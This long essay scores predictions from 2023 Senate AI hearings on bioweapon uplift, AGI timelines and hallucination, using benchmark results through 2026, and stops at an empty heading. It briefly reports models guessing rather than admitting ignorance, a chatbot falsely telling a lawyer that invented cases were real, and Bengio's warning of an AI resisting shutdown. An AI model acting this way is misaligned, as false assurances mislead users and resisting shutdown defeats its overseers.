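The written forecast scores four out of five on the test of precision. It has a subject, a measure, a threshold ("all") and a date, but no probability. No line from the May hearing scores higher. But Anthropic never published its list of missing pieces, because the list would help an attacker. Amodei described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. Outsiders therefore can't check which of the pieces a newer model supplies, which makes the forecast harder to resolve, despite its high score.

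### How straightforward was the extrapolation?

Amodei told the committee that multiplying the number of chips used to train a system by the speed of the chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms gives a rough measure of the system's power. He said the number of chips was growing by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was roughly doubling every year.

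Combined, these rates give about 6-fold to 20-fold growth a year. The total would be at least 32 times its 2023 level by the start of his window, and could be as much as 8,000 times that level by the end.

The formula measures what goes into a model. A prediction about biology also requires knowing how much more input a model needs before it can supply a particular piece of expertise, which the formula doesn't give. Amodei's evidence for that was presumably the six-month study, in which the models had begun to fill in some steps, but not reliably. Abilities that have started to appear often become dependable with more training, but the last few steps of a difficult process may be much harder than the first few, and a trend in chips would not show that.

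Russell and Bengio pointed the committee to an exercise in which chatbots gave MIT students guidance about potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Russell's account is alarming, but he mentions no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much the chatbots added to what the students could have found by searching.

### What happened by the end of the window

The companies' safety decisions are the best evidence for Amodei's prediction. In May 2025, two months before the period his prediction covered, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic said it had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological or similar weapon.

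In July 2025 OpenAI also took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biological capability. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic used firmer language in June 2026 in its system card, a company's report on how it tested a model, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, with its safeguards removed, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model had not crossed its next threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons.

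Anthropic's assessment of Amodei's forecast calls for caution, because he runs the company and it has some commercial interest in seeming to have built something formidable. But these reasons don't fully explain the assessment. OpenAI, a competitor, came to a similar view within two months. Strict safeguards are also a poor way to advertise, because they cost a company money and annoy legitimate users.

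A more serious problem is that the companies made their 2025 decisions because they could not rule the danger out, meaning that their tests were no longer reassuring. A model could do well on every written test of biological knowledge and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory.

Hong and colleagues addressed that gap in a randomized trial published in February 2026. They recruited 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks related to working with viruses. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group.

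This is the best direct evidence against the stronger versions of Amodei's claim. Access to the models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers. If the models could have supplied everything a beginner lacked, far more than one in twenty would probably have finished.

The percentages make the comparison between the groups look much stronger than it is, because only four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. Even if ten people with AI and five without it had finished, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial can rule out a dramatic benefit for novices on the whole sequence, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

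The trial also tested models available around the start of the window, when Amodei's forecast had another year to run. Its participants were novices, while Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 concerned well-resourced actors, who can hire people with laboratory skills and might need a model only for the expertise they can't hire. The trial's result and Anthropic's statement could therefore both be correct.

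### A capability or a risk

Whether Amodei was right depends on what he was forecasting. He said there was a substantial risk that AI systems would gain a particular capability.

If he was forecasting the risk, he did well. By July 2025, two leading companies could not show that their best systems lacked the dangerous ability, and both had changed how they released products as a result. That is roughly what one would expect to see if the risk were substantial. In 2023, a skeptic could reasonably have expected the companies to still be dismissing the possibility two years later.

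If he was forecasting the capability, the public evidence does not show that he was right. By the end of the period, Anthropic was reporting significant help to actors who already had resources, which suggests that models were supplying some important pieces. But nobody had publicly shown that a model could supply "all the missing pieces" to a wide range of people, and the trial gives some reason to doubt that the models of 2025 could.

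The verdict is therefore "partly borne out". By 31 December 2025 the risk had materialized, but the forecast window for the capability had seven months left. As of October 2026 that window has closed, and the full capability has not been publicly proven. Someone with access to Anthropic's list might reach a firmer verdict in either direction.

A Brier score would add little, because the scorer would be guessing at the outcome as well as the probability.

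The warning carried a condition about guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI put guardrails in place, so one can't judge it by what members of the public managed to do with Claude or ChatGPT. Tests on a model with its safeguards removed avoid this problem, which is one reason to give weight to the Mythos 5 finding. Amodei also warned that bad actors might build their own systems, steal existing ones or repurpose open ones, and the big companies' guardrails don't constrain a model that somebody else controls.

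He forecast who would be able to carry out a large-scale biological attack, but he never said that one would happen. So the absence of an attack doesn't count against him, and he would deserve only limited credit if one occurred.

Amodei was far less definite about AI acting on its own. Long-term risks "might sound like science fiction," he wrote, but he believed they were "at least potentially real". In the hearing he said that the risks from truly autonomous models were more than two to three years away but "might not be a whole lot more than that". Auto-GPT had frightened Marcus in May, but Amodei said that such systems were not yet particularly effective and that he saw no great danger in them so far, though they might be "a taste of the future".

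### Bengio's dates, in and out of the hearing room

Bengio testified about human-level AI, which he defined as AI comparable to or stronger than people on most cognitive tasks. He had once thought it was between a few decades and a century away. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told the committee that it could arrive "within the next two decades, and possibly within the next few years". His opening statement gave a looser range, "within a few years or decades", which has no upper limit.

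Bengio attributed the revised range to Hinton and LeCun as well. LeCun gave no dates when he testified eight weeks later, so this is secondhand evidence of his view. If Bengio reported LeCun's view correctly, LeCun, who stressed how far AI was from human intelligence, had much the same timeline in mind as Bengio, who warned about catastrophe.

In a June 2023 question-and-answer post on his blog, Bengio gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence. His written testimony links to that post, but the interval does not appear in the testimony itself or in the discussion at the hearing.

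Bengio then published a slightly different estimate in an August 2023 post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, 2023). According to an excerpt in a linkpost of the same title, he put human-level AI at "5 to 20 years with 90% confidence". The range is the same, but the chance of falling outside it has doubled from 5 to 10 percent, and the milestone has changed from superhuman to human-level AI, though he may have regarded the two as nearly the same. Anyone who quotes "Bengio's 95 percent interval" should say which milestone it was for and that he did not give it under oath.

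The interval runs from mid-2028 to mid-2043, which leaves at most a 5 percent chance of superhuman AI before mid-2028. Yet he told the committee in writing that there was "a significant probability that superhuman AI is just a few years away", and that a timeframe of about five years was especially worrying. The testimony is hard to reconcile with the interval unless "a few years" meant six or seven. A reader of the testimony would probably have guessed a much higher number than 5 percent.

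That doesn't make the warning unreasonable. Bengio argued that society should prepare for unlikely events if they would be bad enough, and that regulators would need more than five years to get ready. A one-in-twenty chance of an unmanageable technology arriving early could justify a lot of preparation. But "significant" can mean either probable or important, and the senators had no way of knowing which he meant.

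Blumenthal again seems to have heard a stronger claim than the witnesses made. "I think all of you agree we're not decades away," he said of superhuman AI, adding that it was perhaps only a couple of years off. Bengio replied that the timing was very uncertain and that it could take a few years or a couple of decades, since research is impossible to predict. Bengio had also made Altman's warning stronger that afternoon, quoting him as saying that AI could go "terribly wrong", when Altman's phrase in May was "quite wrong".

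The blog page also has a method for estimating the chance of catastrophe, which would have been far easier to score than anything said in the room. Bengio asked experts to put a probability on each of four statements, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
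- C: if so, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even if B or C happens, existing defenses will protect us.

The overall risk is approximately P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, treating them as independent. If all four statements are given 50 percent, the risk is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19 percent. Lowering A to 10 percent and raising D to 90 percent brings it under 1 percent. Two people can use this method to find which statement they disagree about, though not to settle who is right.

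His warnings to Congress about catastrophe are harder to test. He wrote that loss of control could emerge in as little as a few years, if an AI concluded that it had to avoid being turned off to achieve its goal. He did not say by when this would happen or how serious an episode would have to be to count. He also said in the hearing that good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". This was one of the few numbers about risk that anyone offered that day, but he gave no starting probability. The reduction could be from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, or from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand.

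Bengio's most confident forecast was much more ordinary. He wrote that the next versions of ChatGPT "will doubtless show significant improvements and make fewer mistakes". The significant improvements came well before the scoring date, but checking whether the newer versions made fewer mistakes requires measurement.

### Russell's missing pieces

Russell is the hardest of the three to score because he was very worried about AGI but doubted that the technology of 2023 could produce it. He told the committee that language models were a piece of the AGI puzzle, but that nobody yet knew the shape of the piece or how it fit.

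Russell was more specific in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*. He wrote that scaling up data and computing power was "unlikely by itself to lead to AGI" and that several conceptual breakthroughs were still needed, including a consistent internal model of the world, a way of accumulating knowledge, and the ability to plan over long periods. He also observed that a language model could not deliberate at length before answering, because its input passed through a fixed number of layers. Many of these points resemble Marcus's.

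Russell's claim about scaling is difficult to resolve because of the words "by itself." Developers have used more computing power since 2023, but they have also changed how they train models. Reasoning models, for example, get around the limit on deliberation that he described. Some people would call this the kind of breakthrough he said was needed, while others would call it a further use of scale, and they would still disagree about whether he was right even if AGI arrived.

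Russell mostly cited other people's estimates of timing. Hinton's was 5 to 20 years, and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, said he would not be surprised by something like AGI within a decade. Russell himself wrote that it was "very difficult" to predict when the missing pieces would be found.

Russell supported this with a story about nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", and that preparing too early is better than preparing too late.

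The story is a good warning against confident denials but poor evidence about when any particular invention will come, since plenty of experts have called something impossible and been right for decades. Russell used it fairly, as an argument for preparing under uncertainty. Like much of Bengio's case, that argument would still hold if AGI were long delayed, so it can't be credited as a forecast.

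Russell did make two predictions, one about the economy and one about the AI industry. He told Hawley that, if things went as expected, AI would eventually account for "the majority of economic output in the United States". This prediction has a measure and a threshold, but no date. He also wrote that developers were unlikely to give up soon on language models as a route to general-purpose AI, because billions of dollars a month were going into the attempt. He was right, although this was among the safest forecasts anyone made that day.

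### Altman and Saunders on AGI

Altman belongs with the warning witnesses because of what he said could go wrong, but he was careful not to say when. His remark that AGI "may take a long time" is consistent with its arrival in 2027, in 2060 or never, since "may" allows for the opposite. "Maybe not super far" contains two hedges, and he did not say how capable the systems he had in mind would be. Models clearly better than GPT-4 appeared before the end of 2025, so he was right if that was all he meant. But because he said "maybe", he would not have been wrong if they had failed to appear.

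The two remarks don't contradict each other, since one was about AGI and the other was about something short of it. It is hard to think of any events that would have proved either one wrong.

Altman was also vague about the worst that AI might do. According to the U.S. Senate's record of 16 May, Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs, and said that the exact effect on them was very difficult to predict. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he thought could happen in many ways. He did not mention human extinction, the subject of his earlier statement.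 He was more specific when Hawley asked about elections. He said that the models' ability to manipulate people and to spread disinformation one on one was "one of my areas of greatest concern".

Saunders testified to the same subcommittee on 17 September 2024, days after OpenAI released o1. He said it was plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years. Unlike Altman, he named a number of years, which end on 17 September 2027. He will have been right if AGI arrives by then, but its absence wouldn't prove him wrong, because he only called three years plausible and gave it as the short end of the range.

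## Whether language models still make things up

On 16 May 2023, Marcus warned senators about the "inherent unreliability of current systems", and Altman told them that the models were "getting more accurate over time". Both remarks can be true, because Marcus was talking about whether errors occur and Altman about whether they are becoming rarer. A model that gets 30 answers in 100 wrong one year and 10 the next has become much more accurate, but its answers still need checking.

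According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Altman said that the technology "definitely still makes mistakes", and he worried that users would check its answers less as the models improved.

People arguing about hallucination tend to conflate three claims: that it persists, that it is not improving, and that nobody can fix it in this kind of system. These claims need to be judged separately because the first two depend on measurement, while the third also depends on why models hallucinate.

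### Where the errors come from

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tries to explain answers like these. Kalai and two of his three coauthors work at OpenAI.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text, and the result is a "base model". Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the text.

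Suppose that a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear there only once. Alan Turing found that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if the developers collected more text, about a fifth of its birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays were missing from the original text. A model that imitates text faithfully will state birthdays for such people about as often as real text does, but it can only guess among 365 dates. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of birthday facts. It will seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many pages repeat it.

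The birthday case follows from a more general result, which links writing true statements to recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. We use the model as the judge, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's own rate of error when it writes then satisfies

error rate ≥ 2 × (failure rate on the test) − V/E − δ

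V/E is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays because 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in real text, and pretraining tends to make it small. A base model that misjudges 10 percent of the statements on such a test will therefore produce errors close to 20 percent of the time or more. The proof assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, but real text contains many, so actual error rates may well be higher.

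This argument doesn't show that hallucination is permanent, although the title of an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), suggests that it is. One limit, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, is that the earlier theorem's framework has no notion of truth and defines a "fact" as a statement that the source documents could contain. By that standard, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement missing from Wikipedia, even a true one.

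The more important limit is that hallucinations are, as Kalai and colleagues write, "inevitable only for base models". Anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by joining a calculator to a fixed list of questions and answers, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Few people would want to use it, but it shows that developers face a choice between more errors and more refusals. They make that choice in the second stage of training.

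### Why guessing pays

In the second stage, developers refine the base model, often to reduce hallucinations. They also want it to do well on benchmarks, the standard tests the industry uses to compare models. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer.

Take a question with four options. A model gives option A a 40 percent chance of being right, B 30 percent, C 20 percent and D 10 percent. These are its expected scores under two marking schemes, one that ignores wrong answers and one that takes off three points for each:

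| Response | Wrong answer costs nothing | Wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0.40 | 0.40 − (0.60 × 3) = −1.40 |
| Pick an option at random | 0.25 | 0.25 − (0.75 × 3) = −2.00 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Under the first scheme even a blind guess beats an honest admission. Under the second the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure, because at exactly 75 percent the expected gain and loss cancel out. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes t the break-even level of confidence. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a 75 percent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

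Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has no idea about the other 40. If it declines to answer those 40, it scores 60 with or without the penalty. If it guesses, it gets about 10 right and gives about 30 false answers. Under the usual marking, guessing raises its score to about 70 and moves it up the leaderboard. With the penalty, its score falls to about −20.

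Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the instructions for each question. They think more hallucination tests would achieve little while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing.

The logic of the marking is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the hallucination in real products it explains. The paper rests on proofs and a survey of benchmarks, and it includes no experiment that retrained a model under different marking. OpenAI also has some interest in putting part of the blame on other people's tests, even though every developer is free to reward its own models for admitting ignorance. Still, the theory predicts that a developer that pushes for higher scores could end up with a model that gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

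### Measurements from 2023 to 2025

The best baseline for the hearing is *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023). In the first week of April 2023, six weeks before the hearing, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short literature reviews on 42 topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit, and then looked up all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18 percent. Among the real references, 43 percent of GPT-3.5's and 24 percent of GPT-4's contained substantive errors, such as a wrong year or volume number. About 26 percent of GPT-3.5's references were therefore real and free of such errors, compared with about 62 percent of GPT-4's.

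By this measure, Altman was right that models were improving when he spoke, and Marcus was right that they still made things up. GPT-4 was far better than its predecessor but still made up nearly one reference in five. It was no better on book chapters, where both models invented 70 percent of the ones they cited.

OpenAI later built SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, whose designers looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that the test has 4,326 questions and that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both answered fewer than 40 percent correctly, often giving a wrong answer when they should have declined. These scores are a poor guide to the models' accuracy in ordinary use, because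 the designers chose the questions for their difficulty.

The trend appeared to reverse in April 2025, when OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Both hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, a test of questions about people, even though reasoning models were supposed to be more careful. The system card reports hallucination rates of 33 percent for o3, 48 percent for o4-mini and 16 percent for o1 (OpenAI, 2025).

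The system card also gives accuracy, which makes the result easier to interpret. Each model's right and wrong answers add up to less than 100 percent. The remainder, which varies by model, is presumably the share of questions the model declined to answer.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 31 | 26 | −12 |

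Out of every hundred questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 did, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. It would therefore score higher than o1 on a test that counts only right answers, but lower if each wrong answer lost a point. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones, but said the cause needed more research. It expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world.

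The theory about guessing predicts exactly this pattern, but the evidence for it is weak because OpenAI changed many things between the two models. It is also one result on one private test. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, and he doubted that the figure justified dozens of headlines. The gap was much smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 got 51 percent of questions wrong and o1 got 44 percent wrong.

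When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that, with web search turned on, the model's answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use were about 45 percent less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's. With reasoning, OpenAI said, they were about 80 percent less likely to contain one than o3's. These figures are more relevant to users than scores on trick questions because the prompts were typical. But OpenAI evaluated its own model, and it is impossible to tell from a relative reduction alone how many errors remain.

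An independent test three months later seemed to show the opposite. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested them on 6,000 expert-level questions. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a hallucination rate of 81 percent. It also tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, at 39 percent.

The 81 percent covers only the questions GPT-5 failed to get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them instead of declining. GPT-5 failed on 61 percent of the questions, so it gave wrong answers to about 49 percent of the full set. That is still poor, but the questions were difficult and the model had to answer them from memory. OpenAI's claim concerned everyday questions with a search engine available, so both results could be accurate.

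The same test shows that some models decline to answer far more often than others. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got only 16 percent of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26 percent. (Artificial Analysis (2025) put the rate at 28 percent in its launch article.) By the calculation used for GPT-5, it gave false answers to about 22 percent of the questions, less than half of GPT-5's share, although it answered far fewer correctly.

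### What the 2026 measurements add

Artificial Analysis has kept its test running, so its results are safer to compare over time than most. Its main score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At the launch in November 2025, only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis listed a top score of 33 by April 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 44 by September, for GPT-6 Astra. The best accuracy rose from 39 to 57 and then to 67 percent.

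This is a substantial improvement in ten months, but most of it seems to have come from models knowing more. In Artificial Analysis's September results, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67 percent, and an overall score of 43. Those figures imply that it answered about 24 percent of the questions wrong, half of GPT-5's share a year earlier. They also imply that when it did not have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one about 70 percent of the time. The lowest hallucination rate on the list, 1 percent, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined nearly everything it could not answer.

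Another repeated test found almost no progress. Language models that write code sometimes tell the user to install software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can then publish malicious code under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeats a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, with about 40,000 responses from each of five newer models. These models invented between 3.63 and 5.02 percent of the packages they mentioned, compared with 3.59 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 study.

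The five newer models were not the strongest available in May 2026, and they included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The result shows that the models many programmers use for speed or price were no safer in this respect than the best model of two years before, but not that the best models had failed to improve. The worst models had improved more than the best, as the title suggests.

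*HalluWorld* (2026) avoids disputes about what is true by asking models about small artificial worlds whose state the testers know completely, such as a grid or a session at a computer terminal. In the terminal version, reasoning models hallucinated on 5.9 to 21.0 percent of the questions and standard models on 26.3 to 56.5 percent. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, which allowed reasoning models 16,384 output tokens (fragments of words) and standard models 256. Most models did worst on questions whose correct answer was "cannot determine". Even the best, GPT-5.5 and o3, got about a quarter of these wrong. This fits the idea that models have learned to answer when they should decline, but recognizing missing information may also be harder than reading off what is there.

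### What web search changes

Web search should reduce hallucinations by letting a model look up facts that appeared once or never in its training data. *HalluHard* (2026) tests this with 950 questions in law, research, medicine and coding, each of which opens a conversation of several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 percent of cases without web search and about 30 percent with it. GPT-5.2, with reasoning and web search, also hallucinated in about 30 percent. Both models were released in the last weeks of 2025, so these results are good evidence of what the leading systems could do on the scoring date, at least with hard questions.

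Halving the rate to 30 percent is a real gain, but search leaves a different problem. A model with search no longer needs to remember a court case, but it has to find the right document, read it correctly and attribute to it only what it contains. In a long conversation, it may also build on its own earlier mistake. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still rewards a guess.

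### Why the rates do not form a curve

Plotting all these results on a single chart of hallucination over time would be misleading, as the table shows.

| Source | What the percentage is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | references in short essays | GPT-4: 18% |
| OpenAI | questions about people | o3: 33% |
| *AA-Omniscience* | questions the model did not get right | GPT-5: 81% |
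| *HalluHard* | cases in hard conversations, without search | Claude Opus 4.5: about 60% |
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | software packages mentioned | five models: 3.63% to 5.02% |

The percentages in these rows don't show a trend, because they are shares of different things. Hallucination would appear to have fallen by about three-quarters between the first row and the last, but to have more than quadrupled between the first and the third. The tests also differ in how hard the questions are, whether the model can search and how they treat refusals. Refusals alone can change a ranking. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package mentioned but the lowest per response, largely because it refused almost a third of the prompts.

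Comparisons between similar tests can be misleading. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the chatbot invented 195 of the 2,736 references (7.13 percent) it supplied for the clinical guidelines of an American society of orthopedic surgeons. That rate is lower than GPT-4's 18 percent in 2023, but close to that of GPT-4o mini, a small and older model. In an earlier study by McCavitt and colleagues on one of the society's other guidelines, GPT-4o mini invented 7.9 percent of 2,556 references. The difference between 7.9 and 7.13 percent is small enough to be chance. The two studies also used different prompts, guidelines and browsing conditions, so comparing them can't establish whether the newer model invents fewer references.

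A comparison of old and new models is sound only if both answer the same questions under the same conditions. Few comparisons meet this standard, and those that do point to large gains on factual questions and small or no gains on some other tasks.

### Errors in use

Test scores don't measure what people ask language models or how they use the answers. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers.

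That figure is not a hallucination rate, because the most common fault, in 31 percent of answers, was missing, misleading or wrong sourcing. About 20 percent of answers had major accuracy problems, including invented details and out-of-date information. An assistant that names last year's officeholder has made a serious mistake, but it may have copied the name from an old page rather than invented it. The broadcasters have an interest in showing that AI mishandles their work, but they are also well placed to judge answers about their own reporting. The assistants were finished products with web access, answering the kind of question people ask.

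In May 2023, shortly after Altman testified, newspapers reported that a New York lawyer had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since kept a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held more than 500 decisions by the end of 2025, most of them from that year.

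The count is evidence that invented citations still reach judges, but not that the models are getting worse. The number of cases depends on how many people use AI to prepare filings, how often the AI invents something, how often nobody checks, and how often a court notices and writes about it. If use grew tenfold while the error rate halved, the count would still rise fivefold. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned what to look for since early 2023.

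The database supports Altman's worry about checking more than it supports what he told Blumenthal, that users knew to check. Lawyers have a professional duty to check, and free or familiar tools for looking up a case, yet hundreds of court filings contained invented material. However, nobody knows how many lawyers did check and caught the mistake.

Marcus told the committee that the systems were "going to hallucinate medical advice", so medicine is the most relevant field for checking his forecast. In the orthopedic study, fewer than half of ChatGPT-5's references were correct in every detail, and only 8 percent of queries produced a list with no errors. The standard was strict, since a single wrong page number made a reference count as incorrect. But a doctor or patient who checked the references would regularly have found errors, and about one time in fourteen would have found that the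 source did not exist.

Marcus's forecast was literally correct. He probably meant the stronger claim that such errors would be common enough to hurt patients, which remains unresolved. An invented reference can accompany good advice, and counting invented references doesn't measure how often patients acted on bad advice and were harmed.

### Three claims, three verdicts

| Claim | Did a witness make it? | 31 December 2025 | October 2026 |
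|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination persists | Yes, Marcus, by implication | borne out | no change |
| It does not improve | No | wrong | no change, but on firmer evidence |
| It cannot be fixed in this kind of system | Not in so many words | not resolvable | no change |

Marcus earns credit for the first claim because it was a prediction as well as a description of the systems in 2023. The prediction was not bold, since Altman agreed that the systems made mistakes at the time and gave no date by which the mistakes would stop. But many people in 2023 expected hallucination to be a temporary fault of early products, and the best systems at the end of 2025 still hallucinated often on hard questions. Even a low rate of hallucination can cause serious problems in a task with many steps, because one false statement can spoil everything after it.

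The second claim is wrong, but Marcus never made that claim to the senators. On the scoring date, the evidence against it was weaker than one might expect, because much of it came from OpenAI's own account of GPT-5. The gains that Artificial Analysis recorded in 2026 make the case against the claim much stronger.

Altman's remark about growing accuracy was true, but under the rule of narrower readings it counts as a description rather than a forecast, so he gets no credit for foresight. Read as a forecast, it was partly right. Models answer more questions correctly than they did in 2023, but o3 gave more false answers about people than o1 did, and some newer models name software packages that don't exist about as often as GPT-4 Turbo did.

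Marcus came closest to making the third claim when he used the word "inherent", which on the narrower reading covers only the models of 2023. He also told Senator Kennedy that he would not rely entirely on current technology, which he thought "poor at behaving in ethical fashion and behaving in honest fashion". He doubted the approach but did not rule out a fix. His 2024 prediction that no robust solution would appear comes from his published work, not his testimony.

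The theory doesn't settle the matter either. The proofs show that a base model will make errors if it imitates text faithfully, but nobody sells a plain base model as a finished product. People who agree on every error rate could still disagree about whether a language model with a search engine, a long reasoning process and training that rewards "I don't know" is the same kind of system, or whether developers concede Marcus's point by adding those parts. They could also disagree about whether "fixed" means no errors or only fewer than a careful person would make.

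## Whether progress in reasoning and planning levelled off

Marcus told senators in May 2023 that people would one day look back on the AI of the time as unreliable, unable to plan and limited in its reasoning. Language models kept making up facts, but they became far better at reasoning. In late 2024, though, a well-informed person had good reasons to expect that improvement to stall.

### Who thought language models were near their ceiling

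Someone who says that language models are near their limit may mean that systems built on them will stop improving, or only that making the models bigger will stop helping. The second claim doesn't imply the first, because developers can improve models in other ways.

Neither Marcus nor LeCun predicted a general halt in progress when they testified in 2023. Marcus came closest when he complained about building bigger versions of something unreliable. In November 2024, after discouraging news reports about the largest new models, he went further and announced in his newsletter that diminishing returns were confirmed.

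LeCun's public statements also became stronger after he testified. In September 2023 he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that language models had "limited abilities to reason". In May 2024 he told the Financial Times that they "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term" and could not plan hierarchically, according to OODA Loop's summary of the interview, *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*. Planning hierarchically means splitting a goal into subgoals and then into steps, as when a traveler picks a flight before working out how to reach the airport. The Financial Times also reported that he thought such models would never reason and plan like humans. He was working on a different kind of system, which he thought could take ten years.

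A month earlier, The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024) reported his view that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. He called them "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" on the path to that goal, in a passage that OODA Loop also quotes.

The senators therefore heard the more careful version. "Limited" leaves room for improvement, while "cannot" and "any" leave almost none.

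### The case for a plateau

On 9 November 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Bloomberg reported within days that Google and Anthropic were also getting less than they had hoped from their newest models. OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, a well-known advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

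Much of this evidence came from unnamed sources, but it deserved weight because the companies had every reason to want the opposite story told.

It also fitted *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which found that a model's error in predicting text is roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Cutting the remaining error by another 11 percent takes a hundred times the original computing power. Developers had kept paying for more computing power because small improvements in prediction had brought large improvements in useful skills, and the November reports suggested that this was happening less.

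OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a muted reception. Altman had warned that it was expensive and would not set benchmark records. People were underwhelmed because, by OpenAI's own figures, it did far worse than o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, GPT-4o got 9 percent, GPT-4.5 got 37 percent, and o3-mini got 87 percent. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers that summer.

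The larger model was clearly better at mathematics but poor value for money. If larger training runs had been developers' only option, progress might well have appeared to level off in 2025.

### How reasoning models work

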